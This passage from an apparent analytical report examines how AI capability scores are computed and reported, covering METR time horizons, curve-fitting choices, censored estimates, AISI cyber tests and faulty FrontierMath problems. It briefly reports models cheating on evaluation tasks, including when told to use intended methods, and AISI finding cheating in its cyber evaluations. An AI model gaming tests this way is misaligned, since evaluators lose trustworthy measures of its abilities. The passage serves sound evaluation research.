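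The model cheated more often with one of the instructions than with the original prompt. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, says that the model cheated in 16 of 20 runs (80%) with the original prompt and 19 of 20 (95%) when METR asked for methods "the task's designer likely intended". That difference could easily be chance. The experiment covered one model and one task, so it does not contradict METR's later view that wording can matter. It does suggest that evaluators can't rely on an instruction to stop models from cheating.

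METR could also fix the fault that the model exploited and rerun the task. The new runs would show whether the model can do the work, which none of the three scoring rules can establish. But repairs take time, and a capable model may find another fault. METR would also have to check whether earlier models had benefited from the same fault before comparing their results with the new ones.

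## Checking how much the number depends on analysis choices

After deciding how to score the runs, an evaluator must also choose a curve, decide which tasks to include and assign each task a length. In March 2026 METR changed these choices one at a time to see how much its results changed. It concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% time horizon of any model it had measured and so had the fewest failures to constrain its curve.

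| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, after the March correction | 11 h 59 min | About 70 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes scored as a success | 9 h | Over 2 h |
| Other curve shapes | Up to 35% shorter | Up to 100% longer |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | About 50 min |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | 10–15% shorter | Smaller change |
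| Rough correction for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |

### The regularisation error

METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6, soon after the model's release in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, and the estimate fell by 17% to 11 hours 59 minutes.

The mistake involved regularisation, a common technique that penalises extreme parameter values so that a fit does not follow random noise in the data. METR's method was meant to find the horizon and slope that make the results most probable. As METR explains, the old code instead maximised

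C · Σ w (S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)) − β²

with C set to 10. The last term grows with the slope β, so the code chose flatter curves than the results supported. The penalty is still in the code, but C is now 100,000, which gives the data so much weight that the penalty has no practical effect.

Flattening a curve tilts it around the region where the data constrain it most. For example, the corrected curve for Opus 4.6 has a slope of about 0.6 and predicts a 66% chance of success on a four-hour task. If the slope drops to 0.5 and the four-hour figure stays at 66%, the 50% horizon rises from 12 hours to 15, while the 80% horizon falls from 71 minutes to 56. For a weak model, the data constrain the curve most at a point below 50%, so a flatter curve crosses 50% at a shorter task length. This matches METR's finding that the error had lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models, shortened those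 of weak ones and generally shortened the 80% horizons of both.

### Failures on very easy tasks

In its most surprising check, METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. This improved the model's results, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled.

The cause is the same as for the invented Model B, whose horizon rose when it failed a one-hour task. With a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 1, the logistic curve predicts one failure in about 8,600 attempts at a five-second task. Real models fail easy tasks more often than that, so the fitted curve is flatter. With a slope of 0.6, it predicts one failure in 230. After METR removed those failures, the curve could follow the steeper decline on longer tasks, and the new pair of horizons implies a slope of at least 0.9.

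Opus 4.6 was the only model whose 50% horizon fell substantially in this check. METR attributes the drop to the model's horizon being near the upper end of the suite's range, where there are no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the curve. A quarter of the model's reported horizon therefore depended on tasks that take people less than 15 minutes.

### Other curve shapes

METR then fitted 11 alternatives to its standard curve. Several limit the influence of failures on easy tasks. One multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so the predicted failure rate is never below 1 in 200. METR based this figure loosely on research into how often people fail at trivial tasks. Another replaces the logistic function with one based on the Cauchy distribution, which approaches 100% much more slowly. METR also tried minimising the squared difference between predicted and observed success rates.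 Under that rule, the penalty for any failure is at most 1, whereas under the standard rule it is 6.9 for a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% and keeps growing as the prediction approaches 100%.

A Weibull curve, which comes from survival analysis, treats failing a task as death and task length as age. Four other methods assume no formula. The simplest averages the success rate over all tasks within a factor of two of a given length.

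For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5, and the 80% horizons differed by a factor of two. Estimates for other models generally varied less.

To compare the methods, METR left out one task family at a time, fitted each curve to the remaining data and checked how well it predicted the results on the missing family. The best predictor was a logistic curve with one slope shared by all models, apparently because estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information. METR's figures imply that this version puts Opus 4.6 at about 8.4 hours, 30% below the published estimate. The shared slope works out to about 0.84, which is steeper than the slope METR gets when it fits Opus 4.6 alone.

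This is a good but not decisive reason to prefer the lower figure. Several other methods did nearly as well, including the old version with the regularisation error. Predicting results for a missing task family also tests a curve only at task lengths already in the suite, and two curves can agree closely at those lengths but cross 50% at quite different points.

### Leaving out the public tasks

A developer could train on the suite's public tasks, by accident or on purpose. METR therefore recalculated every horizon from the private tasks alone. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, some up and some down. The horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

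Almost all of the fall came from the five machine-learning research tasks that TH1.1 takes from RE-Bench. METR compared Opus 4.6 with its predecessor, Opus 4.5, on the public tasks that the older model did not always solve. Four of them were RE-Bench tasks:

| RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 success rate | Opus 4.6 success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small chat model by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
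| Get a language model to solve as many competition programming problems in Rust as possible | 25% | 100% |
| Predict the best way to spend a training budget | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a damaged language model | 50% | 100% |

This is what one would expect if the newer model had seen the tasks in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on other tasks where the goal is to make a program or model as fast or accurate as possible, which is mostly what RE-Bench tests. METR suspects that the fall just reflects how much a few tasks can move the result.

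That explanation is plausible, but it leaves the horizon ambiguous. If the model really is strong at optimisation, its horizon depends on what share of the long tasks involve optimisation. A suite with two RE-Bench tasks instead of five would have been just as defensible and would probably have produced a shorter horizon.

Unlike the other checks, this one also shortened the 80% horizon. Removing successes on long tasks lowers the whole right-hand side of the curve rather than steepening the middle.

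### Errors in the task lengths

METR's standard analysis treats the length of each task as exact. The simplest way to test how much this matters is to cap every length at eight hours. Doing so reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by 10 to 15%, which still leaves Opus 4.6 above ten hours. Some reduction was inevitable because shorter task lengths produce shorter horizons. But after the cap, the model still had a better than even chance of success on the longest group of tasks, so its high estimate did not come only from a few greatly overestimated lengths.

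The cap does not correct errors in task lengths below eight hours. A task listed at six hours might actually take two. To correct for errors at all lengths, METR used simulation and extrapolation (SIMEX), which adds more error to the data, measures how the result changes, and projects backwards to estimate the result without any error.

METR first measured how much successful human times for the same task differ, and how far researchers' estimates were from measured times where it had both. From these it set the size of the simulated errors, with larger errors for researchers' estimates and smaller ones for tasks that several people had completed. It then created 200 altered copies of the data at each of several noise levels, refitted the curve to each copy and described the average effect as

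horizon with added noise ÷ observed horizon = exp(kλ)

where λ is the amount of added noise, with 1 meaning as much again as the data already contain, and k is a number estimated from the simulations. Setting λ to −1 gives the estimate for error-free lengths. For Opus 4.6, the fitted relationship implies that doubling the noise lengthens the horizon by 57% on average. Removing the noise should then divide the horizon by 1.57, which gives 7 hours 38 minutes.

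Noise has this effect because it makes the model's success rate seem to fall more slowly with task length than it really does. This happens, for example, if some two-hour tasks are labelled as eight hours and some eight-hour tasks as two. The fitted curve is then too flat, with the same consequences as the regularisation error. In METR's simulations, noise made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5 but consistently shortened 80% horizons.

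METR repeated the correction with other curves and with only the private tasks. The figures below are 50% horizons for Opus 4.6, in hours. The first column is calculated from the percentage changes METR reports.

| Curve | All tasks, uncorrected | All tasks, corrected | Private tasks, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 12.0 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Logistic with a 99.5% limit | 11.2 | 7.1 | 5.2 |
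| Logistic with a shared slope | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.6 |
| Weibull | 11.2 | 6.8 | 5.2 |

The correction brings the four curves close together. The shared-slope version was much lower than the others before the correction and hardly changes, which suggests that it had little of the distortion to begin with.

The size of the correction for noise is very uncertain. When METR added as much noise as the data already contain, the horizon of Opus 4.6 stayed the same in some simulations and rose by 150% in others. SIMEX also assumes that the trend seen when errors are added to the task lengths would continue if errors were removed, which METR cannot test because it can only add them. METR roughly concludes that correcting for noise could lower the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40%. For leading models in general, METR suggests a reduction of about 30% but cannot rule out anything from no reduction to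 60%.

### What it means to stay inside the interval

Most of these changes lower the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6, and many raise its 80% horizon, because METR's standard curve is probably too flat for this model. Rare failures on easy tasks and errors in the task lengths both flatten the curve. Reducing either effect makes the curve steeper, which brings the two horizons closer together.

All the results stay within the model's 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR concludes that the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than the choice of analysis. Two further changes, dropping the very short SWAA tasks and weighting every task equally, moved the horizons by less than 10%.

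The comparison supports that conclusion, but the interval is so wide that quite different estimates would still fall inside it. The interval also describes random variation, which could raise or lower the estimate, whereas nearly all the checks lower it. Someone who accepts METR's preference for curves that predict better should therefore expect a horizon somewhat below 12 hours, perhaps 7 to 10. The corrected results for private tasks come close to the interval's lower limit, but they combine two adjustments that both lower the estimate, and one of them removes successes that may be genuine.

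These checks give much less information about the upper limit. METR calculated only point estimates for the noise correction, so there is no corrected interval to replace the one that reaches 66 hours. METR also did not test every choice that might raise the result. Its January note on limitations discusses two such choices. METR could account for failed human attempts, or it could use the ordinary average of several people's times instead of the geometric mean, which would increase the averages by about 25%. Either change would increase the estimated task lengths, and therefore every model's horizon.

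### A reanalysis with a flexible curve

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They questioned the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Their first statistical model is

log odds of success = α − β f(log₂ t)

where α is the AI model's ability, t is the task's length and the function f converts length into difficulty. In METR's method f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian use a spline, a smooth curve made of several pieces joined end to end, which can bend wherever the data bend. They require only that difficulty never falls as tasks get longer.

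METR had also tried fitting a separate spline for each AI model, but these splines predicted no better than the simpler curves. Nguyen and Fithian fit one spline to all 26 models at once, so every model's results help determine the spline's shape.

Their second version adds item response theory. Each task now has its own difficulty, which is the value expected for its length plus adjustments for its family and for the task itself. If many AI models that usually solve ten-minute tasks fail a particular one, the method rates that task as hard for its length. It also treats repeated attempts by one model at one task as partly redundant. It calculates a time horizon by averaging over the likely range of difficulties for tasks of a given length.

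Nguyen and Fithian tested both versions by predicting results on task families they had left out. Both did better on average than the logistic curve with a shared slope on all 12 measures. The shared-slope curve did better than METR's standard curve on 11 of the 12, which agrees with METR's own finding.

The improvement comes mainly from older AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Their horizons fall in the range where task difficulty hardly rises with task length. Some of the new estimates lie outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the two new curves nearly match the shared-slope logistic.

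This agreement makes it less likely that a bend in the curve within the tested range has distorted the strongest models' results. But the agreement is with the shared-slope curve, which gives Opus 4.6 about 8.4 hours in METR's study, so it does not confirm the published 12 hours. It also provides no evidence about tasks longer than 30 hours, because the spline continues as a straight line beyond the last data point and so relies on the same kind of assumption as METR's curve.

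Nguyen and Fithian also suggest reporting the ability α directly when the conversion into hours is in doubt. Their rescaled ability scores match the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). An ability score is not expressed in hours of human work, but like the horizon, it has no finite estimate for a model that solves every task.

### Single horizons and doubling times

In a November 2026 LessWrong analysis, ErnestScribbler examined the human times instead of the curve. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%, which supports METR's expectation that ignoring them shortens the horizons. If an increase of that size applied to Opus 4.6, it would roughly cancel the reduction from METR's noise correction.

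Doubling times barely changed in that analysis, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. A systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. If horizons double every four months, such an error would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by about five months.

This sturdier trend can't establish the horizon of a model beyond the ceiling. It comes from models that METR could measure, and the next model may be ahead of it or behind. The trend's shape is also uncertain. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four plausible trends to the TH1.1 data with another item-response model. All four fitted about equally well and agreed about past progress, but their predictions diverged strongly. Moss treats the human times as exact, so the true uncertainty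 is larger.

ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time but can't be checked with the public data. If so, the measured times for those tasks are shorter than a typical professional would need, the horizons of recent models are too low relative to those of older models, and progress has been faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

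METR's January note argues that even an error that grows with task length would have little effect on the long-run doubling time, because the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000. METR is less confident about recent changes in the growth rate. Tom Cunningham of METR pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could make the acceleration in 2025 look larger or smaller than it was.

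## Choosing between an estimate, a lower bound and no number

Once the checks have shown how fragile a result is, the evaluator decides what to publish. It can give the estimate with its confidence interval, give only a lower bound, report a result at a stricter success level that still falls within the tested range, or publish no number. The decision is hardest when the best estimate lies just beyond the task lengths the suite covers well, as it did for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026.

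### An estimate with a wide interval

Three months earlier, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows that even such an imprecise estimate can help check a forecast. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be under 15. By February, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already half her median. She does not take the 12 hours literally, but she concluded from it that her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

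A lower bound would have been less useful to her. "At least 5.3 hours" is consistent with almost no progress since Opus 4.5, whose horizon she gives as about five hours. Unlike the estimate, it doesn't show that the newer model did clearly better on the same tasks.

The argument against publishing an estimate is that people will use it for comparisons it cannot support. In its January note on limitations, METR says it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Near the test's ceiling, even a twofold difference between two estimates may not reflect a real difference in capability.

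### METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview

METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, during a limited period in March 2026 and added the result to its results page on 8 May. The Decoder reports that METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR described this as "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks" and gave no precise estimate. On the same day it added the notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

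"At least" normally introduces a lower bound, but the interval shows that 16 hours is not a lower bound in the statistical sense. The interval starts at 8.5 hours, so a true horizon of 10 or 12 hours would be consistent with the data at the usual standard of evidence. A 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side. An evaluator who cared only about the minimum could leave 5% below it, which would raise the bound slightly, to between 9 and 10 hours. (This assumes that the best estimate was between 16 and 20 hours and that the lower half of the bootstrap results was roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale.)

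The 16-hour figure is the upper limit of the range in which METR trusts its suite. METR's best estimate was above that limit, but METR declined to say by how much. The 95% interval starts at 8.5 hours, so reading the result as "METR is 95% sure that the horizon exceeds 16 hours" nearly doubles the lower bound. A fuller wording would be that the best estimate is above 16 hours, the limit of reliable measurement, and that the 95% interval starts at 8.5 hours.

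METR withholds an estimate when it has too few tasks of the relevant length, and only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. If it had gone by the width of the interval instead, it would have withheld the estimate for Opus 4.6 before the one for Mythos Preview, because the upper bound is 12.5 times the lower bound for Opus 4.6 and 6.5 times for Mythos Preview. An advantage of counting tasks is that an evaluator can set the limit above which it gives no estimate before testing any model. But METR announced its limit together with the first result to exceed it, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have set the same limit for a different result.

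METR also said that its suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best models publicly known at the time. Two models labelled "at least 16 hours" may therefore differ noticeably in how many of the long tasks they solved. An evaluator can preserve that information by publishing the number of long tasks each model solved, which doesn't require fitting a curve.

The result also has a limitation unrelated to the ceiling. Alexander Barry, who wrote METR's March note on modelling assumptions, points out in an online comment that METR tested a version from before the 7 April launch, and that it seems notably less capable than the one Anthropic released. The released model's horizon is therefore probably longer than whatever value METR's data would have given.

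### What a statistical lower bound of 16 hours would need

To claim with 95% confidence that a model's 50% horizon exceeds 16 hours, an evaluator has to rule out that the model succeeds only half the time on tasks of that length. A model with that success rate, attempting five independent tasks once each, would solve all five with probability (1/2)^5, or about 3%, and four or more with probability 6/32, or about 19%. The claim requires this probability to be no more than 5%, so five successes out of five would be enough, but four would not.

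With only five tasks, a stronger model would usually miss this standard too. A model that succeeds at 80% of such tasks has a 33% chance of solving all five. The table shows how a stronger model's chance of meeting the standard rises with more tasks.

| Independent tasks of 16 hours or more | Successes needed | Chance of passing if true success rate is 50% | Chance of passing if true success rate is 80% |
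|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3% | 33% |
| 10 | 9 | 1% | 38% |
| 20 | 15 | 2% | 80% |
| 30 | 20 | 5% | 97% |

An evaluator would want at least 20 independent tasks longer than 16 hours before it could expect to confirm that a strong model's time horizon exceeds 16 hours. Errors in the task lengths would raise that number. If some of the "16-hour" tasks really take 10 hours, a model could pass the test with a horizon below 16 hours.

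TH1.1 can better support a lower bound of eight hours. It has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and a model would need to solve 21 of them to support that bound if the tasks were independent. Some belong to the same families, so the real requirement is higher. METR's lower limit of 8.5 hours for Mythos Preview is close to what one would expect from a suite with this many long tasks, but METR calculated it by fitting a curve to all 228 tasks, so the shorter tasks also contributed.

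Running each task several times doesn't solve the problem, because runs of the same task aren't independent. Suppose a model can solve half of all tasks of this length, and either always or never solves a given task. If an evaluator runs each of the five longest tasks six times, the model has a 19% chance of solving at least four of them, and so of succeeding in at least 24 of the 30 runs, more than the 20 that might seem enough from the table. If the runs were independent, the chance of at least 24 successes would be about 1 in 1,400, so an evaluator who counted runs instead of tasks would mistake a fairly likely result for overwhelming evidence.

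Real models fall between the two extremes. If the correlation between any two runs on the same task is ρ, then for estimating an average success rate, n runs carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, for example, six runs count as 1.2. Nguyen and Fithian's item-response model and METR's bootstrap both allow for this correlation.

### Withholding a number when the data are public

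METR chose not to give a precise figure for Mythos Preview, but others can still calculate one, because METR links to its analysis code and raw data from the results page. Nguyen and Fithian used the public data to refit the horizons of 26 models, the last of which is Mythos Preview, so it seems that anyone with some statistical training can produce an estimate for it in hours.

Withholding a number then only determines which numbers METR vouches for. A journalist who writes "METR found a horizon of 17 hours" would be attributing to METR a claim it chose not to make. The benefit is modest, but keeping the data private would be worse, because outsiders could no longer check the result or try other curves. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis depended on access to the data.

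If the caution appears only on the web page, people who download the data file to draw their own chart or fit their own trend may never see it. A file that contains fitted values outside the reliable range should have a column that marks them.

### How other sciences report values beyond a limit

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a trial ends before half the patients have died. If a trial follows 100 patients for two years and 70 are still alive at the end, the researchers know that those 70 survived for at least two years, but not how much longer they will live. Statisticians call these observations right-censored. Median survival is the time by which half the patients have died, and only 30 had died when this trial ended, so the researchers report "median not reached". They also report that 70% were alive at two years and, where the data allow it, a lower confidence limit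 for the median.

A 50% time horizon, like median survival in a clinical trial, is the point at which a falling curve crosses one half. If a model solves more than half of the longest tasks, an evaluator could report "50% horizon not reached within the suite", together with the success rate on those tasks and the lower limit of the interval. All three describe the tested range. Health economists sometimes extend survival curves beyond the end of a trial, for example to estimate a drug's lifetime benefit, but they usually compare several formulas because the extensions can differ greatly.

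The mathematics of the time horizon is closer to that of toxicology than to that of survival studies, which follow each patient over time. A model passes or fails each task separately, much as each animal in a toxicity test receives one dose and lives or dies. Toxicologists often fit a logistic curve to such results against the logarithm of the dose to find the dose that kills half the animals (the LD50). For substances of low toxicity, they may test only one high dose, commonly 2,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. In one standard version of this test, they use up to five animals and report the LD50 as greater than 2,000 milligrams per kilogram if at least three survive.

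That "greater than" has the same weakness as METR's "at least". If the dose kills exactly half of all animals, there is a 50% chance that at least three of the five tested will survive. Toxicologists accept this because they use the result to sort substances into broad hazard classes, and a more precise answer would require more animals. METR's wording can serve a similar purpose for readers who want to know roughly how capable a model is, but it is a poor basis for a decision that depends on whether the horizon is above 16 hours.

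Chemical laboratories follow the practice closest to METR's notice about 16 hours. Before using a method to measure the concentration of a drug in blood, for example, a laboratory tests the method on samples of known concentration. The upper limit of quantification is the highest concentration at which the results are accurate and repeatable enough, often within 15% of the true value. The instrument may still display a number for a stronger sample, but instead of reporting it as a measurement, the laboratory reports "above the limit" or dilutes the sample and measures it again.

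Evaluators have no equivalent of these known samples, because nobody knows any model's true horizon. METR therefore had to base its limit on the number of long tasks and its own judgement. Evaluators also can't dilute a model, but they can extend the test instead, as METR did for the November update by Kinniment and colleagues.

Censored values, which are reported only as lower bounds, can distort a trend if an analyst treats them as exact. Suppose four models appear at four-month intervals with true horizons of 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours, a doubling time of four months. If the analyst records the last one as 16 hours because the evaluator reported "at least 16", a straight line fitted to the logarithms gives a doubling time of 5.7 months. Leaving such models out can also bias the trend, because it removes the ones that improved fastest. The standard solution is to fit the trend using the probability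 that a censored model's horizon lies above the limit, instead of a specific value.

Survival methods could also improve METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. If a person gives up on a task after six hours, the task would have taken that person more than six hours. A survival analysis can use this information, which METR's method discards.

### Asking for more than 50% success

Some commentators said after the Mythos Preview result that the model had "broken" METR's graph. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls this a red herring, because the test has reached its limit only at "the arbitrary 50% success level". He argues that the same tasks leave plenty of headroom at 80% success and even more at 95%. He also considers reliability the central weakness of current AI, which a graph of 50% success does not address.

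Marcus is right about the headroom, since the shorter 80% horizon can fall among task lengths of which METR has more examples. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, an outside forecast, uses Anthropic's scores on an internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index to predict METR's results. For Mythos Preview, it predicts a 50% horizon of 40.3 hours and an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours. It adds that METR is unlikely to report 50% values this high, because they exceed the length of the longest task. The suite has at least 31 tasks longer than 5.5 hours, so if the forecast is right, METR could compare the model's 80% horizon with those of later models for some time.

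But METR reads the 80% horizon off the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, so an 80% figure for a model near the ceiling also depends on the few tasks at the top of the suite. It can even fall when the model solves more of them. METR's January note, written before Marcus's article, calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought/robustness check".

The 80% horizon can be more sensitive to the choice of curve than the 50% horizon, even when the 80% horizon is well inside the tested range. METR (2026) found this for Opus 4.6 in its March note.

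The problem is worse at a 95% success rate. The odds are then 19 to 1, so METR's formula gives a 95% horizon of h·(1/19)^(1/β). For Opus 4.6, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of about 0.6, the result is roughly five minutes. In the check that scored every task under 15 minutes as a success, the curve is steeper and the 95% horizon is more than 20 minutes. The failures on easy tasks therefore change the estimate by a factor of about four, and faults in the tasks might have caused some of them.

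METR estimates that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths to measure a 99% horizon, which is more than TH1.1 has in total. Even then, a model with a true success rate of 99% would fail only about three tasks per band. The measurement would therefore be reliable only if far fewer than 1% of the tasks were broken or wrongly scored. If faulty tasks capped all models' scores at 98%, METR would estimate their 99% horizons as zero.

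This is also why the 50% level is less arbitrary than Marcus suggests. A few broken tasks hardly affect the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, but they can determine the length at which it succeeds 95% of the time. Some of the headroom at the strictest levels may also not be real, since no model can solve a broken task.

An evaluator can avoid some of these difficulties by reporting the plain success rate in a band of task lengths, such as four to eight hours, with an interval based on the number of task families. That would test Marcus's claim directly, without relying on a curve. It would not replace a statement about the 50% horizon, because the two measure different things. Someone who wants to hand work to a model without checking it needs to know whether the model is highly reliable, and METR agrees that some tasks require a success rate of 98% or more. Misuse may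 be a concern even on tasks where the model succeeds only half the time, since a person who can check the output may need only one success.

### METR's publication policy

METR says its policy is to publish a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate that it "can stand behind". It does not define this standard numerically, such as by a maximum interval width or a minimum number of failures on long tasks. Under this policy, METR has so far published an estimate with a wide interval for Opus 4.6 and a lower bound without a precise estimate for Mythos Preview. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it published three figures in a separate report but considered none of them robust.

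This kind of policy lets METR use judgement where a fixed rule might fail. For example, a rule based only on the interval's width would not catch a model whose runs contained undetected cheating. But outsiders can't predict which results METR will publish, or check that it applies the same standard to every developer. A short published list of criteria would help, even if METR could depart from it with an explanation.

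In early September 2026, METR's results page listed three recent models, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, without time horizons. METR does not say that this was because any of them exceeded the range of its test suite, and it gives several other, more ordinary explanations on the page. For Opus 4.7, the suite's ceiling is at least a possible reason, since the forecast based on Anthropic's internal index put its 50% horizon at 18.8 hours.

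Limited capacity is the main reason METR publishes no number for some models. METR says that it may skip some releases and that readers shouldn't treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. It gives priority to evaluations that help to assess the risks of autonomous AI, though it sometimes tests a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity. The runs for one model should in theory take about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks, because the software or a task often needs fixing and people then have to review the suspicious runs. Open-source models take longer because METR must find a company that can run them correctly without keeping any data from the private tasks.

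The policy also applies only to public models, so METR may have finished testing a model and still be waiting for its release. A missing result can mean that METR has not tested the model, has not finished, cannot publish yet or does not trust the estimate. These reasons imply very different things about how capable the model might be. METR could remove much of the ambiguity by adding a status to each name on its list, such as "not tested", "in progress" or "tested, above the reliable range". Even a status could reveal confidential information about an unreleased model, but all three models on the September list were already public.

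## Reporting results on tests that models complete

Many tests report a percentage or a count of completed steps rather than a time horizon like METR's, so anyone can see when a model reaches the maximum score. The evaluator still has to explain what a full score means, and faults in a test can make the highest achievable score lower than the stated maximum. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Epoch AI and ARC Prize each faced this with one of their hardest tests.

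### A simulated network attack

AISI's test "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, ending with full control of the network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the test, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

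The three finished attempts contributed 32 steps each to that average, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. A finished attempt counts as 32 steps even if the model could have gone further. The average therefore becomes less informative than the completion rate as more attempts finish.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the older one. That increase alone is weak evidence of improvement, because if both versions had a 45% chance of finishing each attempt, their results would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. Better evidence comes from Cooling Tower, AISI's other simulated network, which the newer version finished in 3 of 10 attempts and the older one could not finish.

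AISI said that the older model version's failure on Cooling Tower did not necessarily show a weakness at attacking industrial systems. Cooling Tower focuses on operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment, but the model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections.

AISI concluded from the April result that Mythos Preview is "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone has given it access to the network. This lower bound is a type of target instead of a number of hours. The simulated networks lack the monitoring staff and detection software that real networks often have, and the model is not penalized for setting off alerts. A model can therefore reach step 32 even if real defenders would have stopped it early, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network.

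Cheating could also affect these results. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so completed attempts need the same kind of review that METR gives its suspicious runs.

### Cyber time horizons and token limits

AISI also uses a suite of narrower cyber tasks to estimate time horizons, focusing on the 80% horizon. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more.

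AISI states the conditions along with the number. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it estimates an 80% success rate on tasks that take experts 16 minutes, in its own set-up, with at most 2.5 million tokens per task, and only for tasks similar to those in the suite. (Tokens are the fragments of words in which a model processes text.)

Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth after AISI removed the token limit. AISI still published horizons for both models, but with large upper error bars and a warning that the tasks are too short to show how sharply reliability falls on longer ones. AISI says that without the token limit, success rates are so high that horizons "become impossible to calculate".

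A token limit works like a shorter time limit on an exam. The questions stay the same, but more candidates fail some of them, so the scores spread out again. The drawback is that the horizon then describes what a model can do with few tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the 80% horizon of the leading models rose from about 2 hours to 14 when AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens.

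A tight token limit mainly affects the longest tasks, because the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a person needs. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. AISI therefore treats a score that is still rising when the tokens run out as a lower bound. Evaluators can address this by raising the budget, but they need harder tasks if a model has already solved every task.

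The token limit also changes the apparent speed of progress, since newer models benefit more from extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A doubling time of five months at the lower limit would become about three months at the higher one.

The 14-hour figure warrants some caution because it exceeds the longest task in the suite, which AISI put at 12 hours in May. AISI calculated the figure with a penalised logistic fit, so it may depend partly on the strength of the penalty, as METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 did. It is stronger evidence that the token limit matters than it is of the models' exact horizon.

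### Faulty problems in FrontierMath

Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, consists of research-level mathematics problems. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and Epoch AI's software marks the answer right or wrong. If the stored answer or the problem statement is wrong, a model can do the mathematics correctly and still get no credit.

Such faults lower the real ceiling of the test. If a share f of the problems can't be answered correctly because of faults, then

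score = (1 − f) × success rate on the sound problems

If 30% of the problems are faulty, a model that solves 95% of the sound ones scores 66.5%, and a perfect model scores 70%. The first model could gain only 3.5 more percentage points, but a reader would think it could gain 33.5.

In January 2026, Epoch AI corrected two FrontierMath Tier 4 problems, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. For one problem, the grading software had rejected correct answers from several OpenAI models. The other problem was misstated, so Epoch AI reran it for every model that had scored over 10% on the tier. According to a May notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems.

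Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says that the corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of problems, which was higher than the earlier count. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. If correct answers to those 19 problems had not counted, a perfect model would have scored 62% on the original set. The real maximum was probably higher, because some of the errors may not have affected the marking.

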